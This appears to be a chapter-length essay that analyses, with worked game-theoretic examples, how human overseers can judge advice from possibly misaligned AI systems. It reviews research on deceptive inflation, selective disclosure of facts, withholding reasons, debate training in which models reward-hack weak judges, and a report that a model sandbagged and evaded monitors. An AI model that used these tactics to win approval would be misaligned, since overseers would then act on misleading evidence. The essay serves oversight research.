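Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that human feedback under partial observation carries two risks, which they called deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its work look better than it is, as in the case of the missing log. In overjustification, the AI sacrifices real performance to make its good work visible. Suppose an AI completes 90% of its tasks, but the evaluator can't see the outcomes and rates every task 0.5. If the AI switches to a method that makes every success visible but succeeds only 80% of the time, its average rating rises to 0.8 while its actual performance falls.

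A sceptical evaluator therefore doesn't solve the problem, because scepticism encourages the second kind of distortion. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

### Withholding the reasons

An AI can also control how much the human learns about its reasons. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker, such as a radiologist, who disagrees with an AI. Each looks at two features of a case, a critical one that reveals the answer and one that is noise. Either can overlook a warning sign or be wrong about which feature is critical. They may therefore disagree because the AI spotted something the radiologist missed (attention) or because they interpreted the same things differently (comprehension).

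If the AI shows its reasoning, the radiologist can tell why they disagree. She always changes her mind when the AI points to a sign she missed in the feature she considers critical, but when they differ only in interpretation, she does so only if her own judgment is unreliable enough. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations, the AI picks the critical feature correctly 77.5% of the time, and a radiologist who is right more than about 79% of the time sticks to her view in the second case.

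If an AI gives only its recommendation, the human has to guess the reason. She has to average over the two possible reasons, and the chance that she overlooked something can be enough to persuade her.

In the approval example, suppose the human is inclined to refuse and the AI recommends approval. The action is 99% likely to be safe if the AI noticed something she missed, and 80% likely if it only weighs the same evidence differently. She puts a probability of 0.6 on the first explanation. If the AI gives its reasons, she approves only when it noticed something she missed, and she gains 0.54 per disagreement on average. If it gives no reasons, she puts the probability of safety at 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80, or about 0.91, so she approves every time and gains only 0.14 on average. An AI whose goal was approval would therefore have a good incentive to withhold its reasons.

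Hiding its reasons can also reduce the AI's influence. If she put a probability of only 0.4 on having missed something, the average would be about 0.88, and she would refuse everything the AI recommended, including actions its reasons would have persuaded her to approve. Li and colleagues likewise find that an AI is more persuasive to people with very good judgment when it explains itself. Their result also depends on observers tending to miss real signs. If they tended instead to see signs that weren't there, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive.

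In this model, more information never hurts someone who only wants to be right, so hiding the AI's reasons usually makes decisions less accurate, even when the human and the AI agree. For example, the radiologist and the AI may both consider a scan clear, but the AI may have seen a sign that it considers irrelevant and she would consider decisive. She learns of the sign only if the AI explains its reasons.

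Li and colleagues find an exception when people care about looking competent. If an evaluator can see when doctors defer to the AI on a question of interpretation, doctors with weaker judgment refuse to defer, because only they should and they want to look like the better doctors. If the AI gives no reasons, even the best doctors follow it, because they may have overlooked something. Following it then carries no stigma, and the weaker doctors benefit from its better judgment. Overall accuracy rises if highly skilled doctors are rare enough, but this works by leading the best doctors to give up correct interpretations. Li and colleagues show that letting doctors consult the AI in private can also improve accuracy, which seems a safer remedy where the AI might be misaligned.

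### Choosing which facts to show

Selection can also help a human who has too little time to read everything. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that sees every feature of a case, such as a job application, and shows a human at most k of them. The algorithm shares the human's goal and makes no recommendation. It can show only real features, so everything the human reads is true.

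The best selection of features depends on how the human interprets it. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm chose the features it shows, while a naive reader takes their values at face value and fills in the rest from her prior. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1 and the second is 0 or some odd number B, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one feature, and it shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. A sophisticated reader who knows this rule can work out the feature she doesn't see, so she makes no error. A naive reader's average squared error is (B² + 1)/8. With B = 9 that is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown her the second feature.

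Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. The best selection for a naive reader is also easy to compute when the algorithm may show only a few features, whereas the best selection for a sophisticated reader can be computationally intractable even when the algorithm may show only one.

The test used survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each described by 44 characteristics including market value. The algorithm could not show the market value. A simulated naive reader estimated it and the other characteristics she hadn't seen. The errors below are scaled so that showing her nothing gives an error of 1.

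| What the reader sees | Error |
|---|---|
| The same 10 features for every home | 0.39 |
| 10 features chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 features other than market value | 0.24 |
| As many as help, chosen for each home (typically 25) | 0.13 |

People estimated homes' market values more accurately when they saw ten features chosen by an algorithm than when they saw all 43. The algorithm had access to each home's market value but wasn't allowed to show it, so it picked the features that would lead people towards the right estimate. The features were true, and the selection indirectly conveyed the value.

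The reader was a statistical model, so the result doesn't show how people would respond. When Guo and Spiess replaced it with a simulated sophisticated reader, which they could do for up to three features, the errors on the real homes were slightly larger. They attribute this to the reader interpreting the selection with a model of the housing market that differed from the actual market.

The same skill could also be used to lead a reader to the wrong number. Guo and Spiess note that a misaligned designer could mislead people by failing to highlight what matters most, though they assume a shared goal and leave conflicts of interest to future work.

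In the approval example, suppose there are ten independent facts about an action, and each is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action is safe and 1/3 if it is harmful. A favourable fact doubles the odds of safety, and an unfavourable one halves them. If the human could read all ten, she would approve when at least seven were favourable and average 0.19. But she has time to read only four, which the AI selects, and she reads them naively.

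An AI that shares her goal shows her four favourable facts when at least seven of the ten are favourable, and four unfavourable ones otherwise. She then makes the same decisions as if she had read all ten, and averages 0.19. An AI whose goal is to get approvals shows her four favourable facts whenever it can find them. Four are enough to raise her odds that the action is safe to 16 to 1, so she approves the 44% of harmful actions and 98% of safe actions that have at least four. She loses an average of 1.49. If she knew this AI's goal, she would ask about the other six facts, but that would help only if she could check the answer.

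## When the AI's claims can be checked

The human who read four of the ten facts did badly because she took the AI's selection at face value. Now suppose that she has time to read seven facts, that the AI can't forge any, and that she counts every fact it leaves out as unfavourable. If the AI shows her seven favourable facts, she assumes the other three are unfavourable, puts the odds of safety at 16 to 1, and approves. If it can show only six, she puts the odds at 4 to 1 and refuses. An AI that wants approval now has to show every favourable fact it can, and she makes the same decision she would have made after reading all ten. Her average rises from −1.49 to 0.19, although the AI's goal hasn't changed.

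### Reading silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a general version of this result in 1981, for sellers who can withhold evidence about their goods but can't forge it.

In the software-release example, suppose the AI wants the widest possible release, whatever share is best for the human. If it could only make assertions, none would be credible, and the human would choose 0.5. Now suppose instead that it can either prove what the best share is or stay silent.

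If she infers nothing from the AI's silence, she chooses 0.5 when it is silent, so the AI proves the best share whenever it is above 0.5. She can then infer from silence that the best share is below 0.5, and her best response falls to 0.25. The AI now does better by proving any best share above 0.25, which lowers her response to 0.125, and so on. After ten steps, her response to silence is below 0.001. In equilibrium it is 0, the AI proves the best share every time, and her expected loss is 0 instead of 0.083.

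The AI could also prove something true but vague, such as that the best share is at least 0.3. A sceptical overseer then chooses the lowest share that the statement allows. If the AI knows the best share is 0.9, it gets 0.3 from the vague proof and 0.9 from the exact one, so it gives the exact one.

Scepticism matters most when the human would otherwise go along with the AI. In the approval example, when her prior probability of harm is 0.5, she refuses by default. An AI that wants approvals therefore shows proof of safety whenever it has it, and she gets the benchmark payoff of 0.5. When her prior is 0.05 and she doesn't treat missing proof as a sign of harm, she approves everything, and her average payoff is still only 0.5. If she insists on proof, and proof exists for every safe action, her average payoff is 0.95.

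The argument works only if the AI wants the overseer to know the truth in at least some cases. An AI that wants every action approved meets this condition, because it gains from proving that safe actions are safe. An AI whose interests were exactly opposed to hers would want her to refuse safe actions and approve harmful ones, so it would stay silent about everything. She would then get what her prior gives her, which is 0 at even odds. She also has to know which direction the AI is biased in. If it might want either a wider release or a narrower one, she can't tell which reading of its silence is the sceptical one.

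### When proof doesn't always exist

Some safe actions have no proof of safety, so an AI that offers no proof is not necessarily hiding a danger. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985 for managers who may or may not have news about their firm.

In the approval example, suppose only 60% of safe actions, and no harmful ones, can be proved safe. The AI is then silent for 40% of safe actions and all harmful ones. When it is silent, the odds that the action is safe fall from even to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.29, so the human refuses. She gains 1 from each action the AI proves safe. These are 30% of all actions, so she averages 0.3 out of a possible 0.5. She loses the other 0.2 by refusing safe actions that nobody can prove safe.

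| Safe actions with proof | Probability of safety after silence (prior of harm 0.5) | Average payoff | Probability of safety after silence (prior of harm 0.05) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 |

With the lower prior probability of harm, proof doesn't help the overseer until it exists for about 53% of safe actions. Below that level, she approves even when the AI offers no proof, so her prior determines every decision.

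Proof, unlike advice, doesn't depend on the AI's motives, but when some actions can be proven safe, the AI's unproven claims become less credible. Suppose again that the AI is misaligned with probability m, and that a misaligned AI calls every action safe. Without proof, the human could act on the word "safe" if m was below 1/9. Now she hears an unproven "safe" in only 40% of safe cases, while a misaligned AI still says it in every harmful case. The odds that an action with an unproven "safe" is actually safe are 0.4 to m, so she needs m to be below about 0.044 to act on it. At m = 0.1, she would have followed the AI's word if no proof were available, and averaged 0.05. With proof available for 60% of safe actions, she ignores the unproven claims and averages 0.3.

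False proofs quickly reduce this advantage. Suppose the overseer is sure that the AI is misaligned, and the AI can produce a convincing false proof for a fraction f of harmful actions. A proof is then enough for approval only if 0.6/f is at least 9, which means the AI can forge proofs for at most 1 in 15 harmful actions.

In Dye's own setting, the AI can hide bad news because the human can't tell whether it has any proof to show. Suppose the AI wants the widest release and has proof of the best share 60% of the time, whatever that share is. In equilibrium, the human chooses a share of about 0.39 when the AI shows no proof, and the AI hides any proof that the best share is lower than that. Her expected loss is about 0.050, compared with 0.033 if the AI always showed the proof it had and 0.083 if it never did.

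### Checking a report against known totals

Often the human can't verify individual claims but knows something about the total. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses how much this knowledge protects the human against an AI that may be either fully aligned or trying to do harm.

In their example, a designer knows that a risky treatment will succeed for 40% of a population. She gains 1 by treating a patient the treatment helps, loses 1 by treating anyone else, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Without the AI, she treats nobody. She gives the AI an attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks it how the attribute relates to success.

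Suppose the treatment helps everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. An aligned AI reports this, and she gets 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that the treatment helps nobody in the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything she knows. She treats the larger group, expecting an average payoff of 0.2, but gets −0.6.

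The check on totals stops the AI from inventing successes, but the AI can still report them for the wrong patients. Fudenberg and Liang therefore recommend limiting how many patients the AI's report can affect. If the attribute picks out only 10% of the population, an aligned AI can gain her at most 0.1 and a misaligned one can lose her at most 0.1. The AI can't persuade her to treat the other 90%, because she would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment. That would be at least 45% of the population, and she knows that only 40% needs it.

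This protection fails once the attribute picks out 20% or more. The remaining group is then small enough for the AI to claim that half of it needs treatment, so the AI can choose which of the two groups she treats.

| What the designer gives the AI | Worst case | Best case | Best choice when her weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| An attribute that picks out just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
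| An attribute that picks out 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1/3 |

Her weight on the worst case can be read as her probability that the AI is misaligned, though the model's worst case also assumes the least favorable state of nature. When less than a third or more than two-thirds of the group needs treatment, the middle option drops out. Each extra unit of possible gain then adds exactly one unit of possible loss, so she gives the AI full scope if her weight on the worst case is below 1/2 and none otherwise.

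She can do better if she can also bound how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and she gives the two cases equal weight, so that without such bounds she would gain nothing from the AI. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formula, she then chooses an attribute that can identify patients who certainly need treatment but can never rule out that need for anyone. It picks out about 16% of patients, and at least 16% of any group the AI might point to will need treatment. She gains 0.16 in the best case and loses 0.11 in the worst.

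A check on totals works much better against an AI that only wants approvals than against one that wants harm. Suppose an AI labels a hundred proposals in the approval example, and the human knows that exactly half are safe. Calling them all safe would expose the AI, and if she limits it to fifty approvals, it gains nothing by mislabelling. An AI that wants harm would swap the labels, and she would lose an average of 4.5 per proposal. She should use the labels only if she thinks the probability that the AI wants harm is below 0.1. Letting it recommend ten proposals instead of fifty cuts both the possible gain and the possible loss by four-fifths, but the threshold stays at 0.1.

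### Debate before a weaker judge

A human who isn't sceptical enough might get the missing evidence from a second AI that gains from the opposite decision. If the first AI hides proof that an action is harmful, an AI that gains when the human refuses the action has an incentive to reveal that proof.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed extending this idea to claims that the human can't check unaided. In their method, called debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so it has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

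The approval example shows roughly how good the criticism has to be. Suppose a critic attacks every proposal, and the human approves only when its objections fail to convince her. If the critic wrongly convinces her to reject one safe action in ten, it must also convince her to reject about 90% of harmful ones for her just to break even.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how much debates change people's prior beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life, and chose judges so that about half began with the wrong general view of the topic. The judges picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges could instead question a single model arguing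 for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference easily explained by chance.

So debate can correct a wrong prior, but only modestly. A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time, equally often in both states, would raise the human's probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.576, but she needs 0.9. Part of the gain may come from the debate group's low starting point. The change from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debate didn't cover was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as carrying over to them. Pooling judges through weighted group votes helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

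Language models gained much less as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Groups of models that discussed the answer did no better. In panels of similar models, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even though judges who were right at first were more confident.

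Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a proposer that defends its answer unopposed. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.)

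In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had been told. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but these two conditions are easy to test before relying on a critic.

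They also summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games at a fixed gap in ability between overseer and AI. Debate had the highest success rate, but the rate fell in every game as the AI grew stronger.

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win. Training matters because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked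 at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although the limit sometimes keeps a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. They think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. It's also easier to notice in mathematics, where an answer key exists, than in tasks where people would need debate.

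### Competition among AIs with different aims

Debaters care only about winning, but AI systems from competing companies may each want to steer the user's decision, some in the same direction and some in different ones. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a user can do well even if none of these systems shares her goals, as long as some weighted average of their payoffs comes close to her own.

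Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each has the goal of helping patients recover but is also biased towards the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every relevant company sponsors one, the biases cancel out, and the average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's goal.

Something similar works in the approval example. Suppose two AIs each have the human's payoff plus a private stake. The first gains an extra 10 from every approval, so it prefers that she approve even harmful actions (−9 + 10 = 1). The second loses 10 from every approval, so it prefers that she refuse even safe ones (1 − 10 = −9). The average of the two AIs' payoffs equals the human's payoff.

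The proof starts from any equilibrium. If one of the AIs switched to telling the human everything relevant, she would choose the benchmark action, whichever AI had switched. In equilibrium neither AI would gain from switching, so the average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average is the human's own payoff, so she must already do at least as well as the benchmark. If the average matches her payoff only to within ε, she falls short of the benchmark by at most 2ε.

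Alone, the first AI would choose the flattering safety test from the previous section, which leaves the human with 0. The second AI would prevent this by revealing which passes were false. If the second AI also wanted approvals, it would not reveal them, because full disclosure would reduce approvals from 55.6% to 50%. There would then be an equilibrium in which the human still gets 0, so extra advisers protect her only if their biases differ.

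The result also assumes that each AI commits to a way of conversing and that the human knows it before she asks anything. Collina and colleagues compare this to a company fixing a model's weights and releasing it. But a user may know which product she is using without knowing how its answers vary with the facts. The proof also doesn't rule out the AIs agreeing among themselves to withhold information, because an equilibrium considers only one AI changing its way of conversing at a time.

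The proof also assumes that a fully aligned AI could tell her enough to identify her best action. Collina and colleagues can drop this assumption if she tests all the AIs, picks the one that serves her best on average, and uses only that one. Because the AIs compete to be chosen, she then does nearly as well as she would with a fully aligned AI, as long as her goals still lie near the mix.

To see whether real models might meet the condition, Collina and colleagues asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using up to 100 rewordings of one prompt. They treated the answers to the original prompt as the human's views. A weighted mix of the answers to the reworded prompts came much closer to those views than the answers to any single rewording did. The same was true when the target was average human film ratings or people's answers to opinion surveys. Mixing helps when the answers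 err in different directions, as one would expect from rewordings of a single prompt. If every developer trains its models to please similar raters, the models may share errors that no weighting can cancel.

### Evidence she can see but not understand

All these checks assume that the human can interpret the evidence once she sees it. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that with AI she may not be able to. Two people with different information can usually explain to each other what they know. Under what he calls asymmetric understanding, one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, but the second party's best available understanding of the first is systematically wrong.

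He illustrates the idea with a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake. They had complete information, since they could see the whole board, but misjudged what it meant. The asymmetry disappeared once people worked out why the move was good.

People can sometimes rely on something without knowing how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody explained how it worked until 1971, but doctors could rely on trials because aspirin's effects are stable and it doesn't adapt to being studied. An AI agent might adapt to being studied. Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, but he expects the benefits of AI to outweigh such risks.

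In the approval example, a proof that the human can't follow is worth no more than an assertion if a misaligned AI can produce something that looks just as impressive. If proof exists for 60% of safe actions but she can follow only half of those proofs, her average payoff drops from 0.3 to 0.15. Sometimes, though, she can check a proof without understanding it. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao on proofs that a computer has verified but no mathematician can absorb. Verification may be enough for her to decide whether to approve an action, provided she understands exactly what the computer has verified.

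Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is probably the most accessible evidence about an AI's motives, and it can expose a bad assumption or a plan to cheat. But as Brunnermeier notes, it is another output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. He regards AI systems' explanations of themselves as cheap talk.

The evidence so far suggests that a model's written reasoning is more reliable than cheap talk but falls short of proof. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read a model's reasoning catch misbehaviour more effectively than monitors which see only its actions. This advantage may not survive changes in training or further scaling, according to the paper. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* set out 13 evaluations covering 24 environments to track it.

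Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious works much like silence in Dye's model. It reassures the human only to the extent that a harmful plan would have shown up in it. In the approval example, even if safe actions always come with clean reasoning, she can rely on clean reasoning only if the AI's reasoning reveals more than eight in nine harmful plans.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which has the most recent figures from a developer, reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages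 hidden in innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, so the model may be both better behaved and harder to check.

Later systems could put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI says that keeping reasoning readable remains a core research goal, but that it also needs ways to audit models that don't depend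 on this.

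## How people weigh advice from a better-informed AI

Even an honest AI with good evidence doesn't control how much weight the human gives its advice. She has to combine that advice with what she already believes, and she can give it too much weight or too little.

Suppose the human and the AI each estimate a number, such as the best share of users to give a software release, and their errors are independent and average zero. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. To minimise her expected squared error, the human should weight each estimate in proportion to its precision. If the AI's estimate is nine times as precise as hers, she should give her own a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

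If her own expected squared error is 1, the AI's is 1/9. When she gives her estimate a weight of w, the combined error is

w² + (1 − w)²/9

| Weight on her own estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (the AI alone) | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 |
| 1 (the human alone) | 1.000 |

The overseer's knowledge is useful, because the best combination of her estimate and the AI's is more accurate than the AI's alone. But if she weights the two equally, the error is two and a half times the AI's, so she has plenty of effective influence but is worse off for it. Any weight above 0.2 on her own estimate makes the result worse than the AI's estimate alone. This limit is always twice the correct weight, so it shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is 99 times as precise as she is, the limit is 0.02.

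### What people did with an AI's probabilities

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people use such advice in a large online experiment. American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% were. Participants saw each statement with a link to a web search and the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave of its being true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true, and told participants so. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20.

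In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI would have been alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people shown that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
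| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when its predictions were uncertain, but they would have done better to copy it when it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69.

Participants might have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. Agarwal and his co-authors used judgments made without the AI's help to estimate what participants knew on their own, then compared how participants weighed each source with how Bayes' rule would weigh it. Correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Following Bayes' rule exactly would have raised it by 2.2. The raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true. The breakdown of accuracy gains was not part of the preregistered analysis,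 and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule.

Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an earlier experiment, as Moehring explained to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. More than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but on average its help didn't make them more accurate. They gave about the right weight to their own readings but too little to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Two experiments on different tasks aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

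Fitting the same model to both groups measures these biases. The model raises the odds implied by each source to a power, which would be 1 for both sources if people updated correctly on independent evidence. For the fact-checkers, the power was 0.8 for the AI's odds and 1.6 for their own. For the radiologists, it was 0.26 for the AI's odds and 0.87 for their own.

In the approval example, suppose the AI's evidence favours safety by 99 to 1, and the human has seen a warning sign that is three times as likely when the action is harmful. The correct odds are 33 to 1, and she should approve. If she weighed evidence as the fact-checkers did, she would arrive at about 7 to 1 and refuse. With the radiologists' weights, she would refuse even if she had seen no warning sign, because the AI's 99 to 1 would count as only 3.3 to 1. She would need the AI to report odds of about 4,700 to 1 before she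 approved. (These weights come from other tasks, so an overseer's could be quite different.)

The second stage compared ways of dividing the work, using 80,000 new judgments. The AI's own accuracy is included for comparison:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
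| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

The AI's advice helped people, but letting the AI decide the easy cases helped more. When it did, also showing people its probabilities for the remaining cases added almost nothing. A statistical procedure that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, so the best division of labour lost very little of the combined information of people and the AI.

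This result held even though people contributed useful information on the uncertain statements. When they had the final say on everything, they lost more on the confident cases than they gained on the uncertain ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, using web search. On its own it scored 86.4%. If people made every decision after seeing its probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would be only about 0.4 points higher than the AI's alone, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Some of the model's apparent errors may reflect faulty labels, since 12 of the 20 checked came from wrong or ambiguous ones.

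### When extra information does harm

Good's theorem that free information never hurts assumes that people update correctly, and the radiologists in the earlier experiment didn't. According to Moehring, seeing the AI's assessments made them more accurate when the AI was confident, but less accurate when it was unsure. He attributes this partly to correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. The radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

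Correlation neglect can lead to a bad approval. Suppose the human reads a test report that is five times as likely for a safe action as for a harmful one. She puts the probability of safety at 0.83, so she refuses. The AI then says it also finds the evidence 5 to 1 in favour of safety. If the AI has only read the same report, its view adds no evidence. But if she counts it as new evidence, she multiplies the odds to 25 to 1, puts the probability at 0.96 and approves, with an average loss of 0.67.

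*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when such double-counting outweighs the benefit of the AI's new information. The human estimates a number by combining her prior, her own evidence and the AI's estimate. Their precisions are τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she treats the AI's evidence as independent, her expected squared error is

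1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Without the AI, it would be 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two shows that the AI's help makes her worse off exactly when more than half of its evidence overlaps with hers and

τ_A < (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

In the table below, her prior and her own evidence each have a precision of 1, and 60% of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. The AI is then harmful if its precision is below 0.4.

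| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human who double-counts | Human who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A human who double-counts the information she shares with an AI makes slightly worse decisions with a weak AI's advice than she would alone, and better ones with a moderately good AI's advice. A strong AI does better without her, although she could still improve its decisions if she allowed for the overlap. If the overlap were above 75%, any AI good enough to help her would do better without her.

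Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws more evidence from the same pool, such as medical records, the share that the human already knows stays about the same. To address this, the paper proposes training AI systems to predict what people miss, and Moehring suggests the same for radiology. Double-counting was less of a risk for the fact-checkers, because their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's after controlling for whether the statement was true.

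Even a human who reasons perfectly may be unsure how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can use the AI's predictions and be certain of doing no worse than she would alone. She can request as many predictions as she likes and compare them with her own, but she rarely learns the actual outcome. A scientist, for example, can ask a language model to forecast a thousand experiments but can run only a few.

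For numerical predictions with normally distributed errors, a rule that gives the AI positive weight and guarantees an improvement exists if and only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise)

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that she considers possible, and γ is the highest covariance between the AI's errors and her own. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in her estimates is noise, γ must be below 0.2. If only a fifth is noise, γ must be below 0.08. So the better her own judgment, the less she can tolerate errors shared with the AI.

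Suppose the true values and the AI's predictions each have a variance of 1, and half of the variation in her estimates is noise. Her expected squared error alone is then 0.50. If δ is 0.4 and the errors are uncorrelated, she can use the AI's predictions to guarantee an expected squared error of no more than 0.46. This bound rises to 0.49 when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0.2, she has no guarantee of improvement, and relying on the AI could leave her worse off than ignoring it.

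Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. An overseer who insists on a guarantee therefore has a reason to stick to her own estimate. But if she is willing to put probabilities on how good the AI is and accept the best average result, she can benefit from any information that isn't redundant.

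The AI's advice can also change what the human chooses to find out for herself. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a human who hears the advice, decides how much further investigation is worth the effort, and then acts. They assume she reasons correctly throughout, and ask whether the advice improves her final actions, leaving aside the effort of investigating.

In one example, a patient has one of three conditions. With probability 0.3 the condition is mild and treatment is worth 1, with probability 0.6 treatment is harmful and is worth -3, and with probability 0.1 the condition is severe and treatment is worth 3. Without the AI, the doctor orders tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Testing uses up 0.244 of that value, which leaves her with 0.120.

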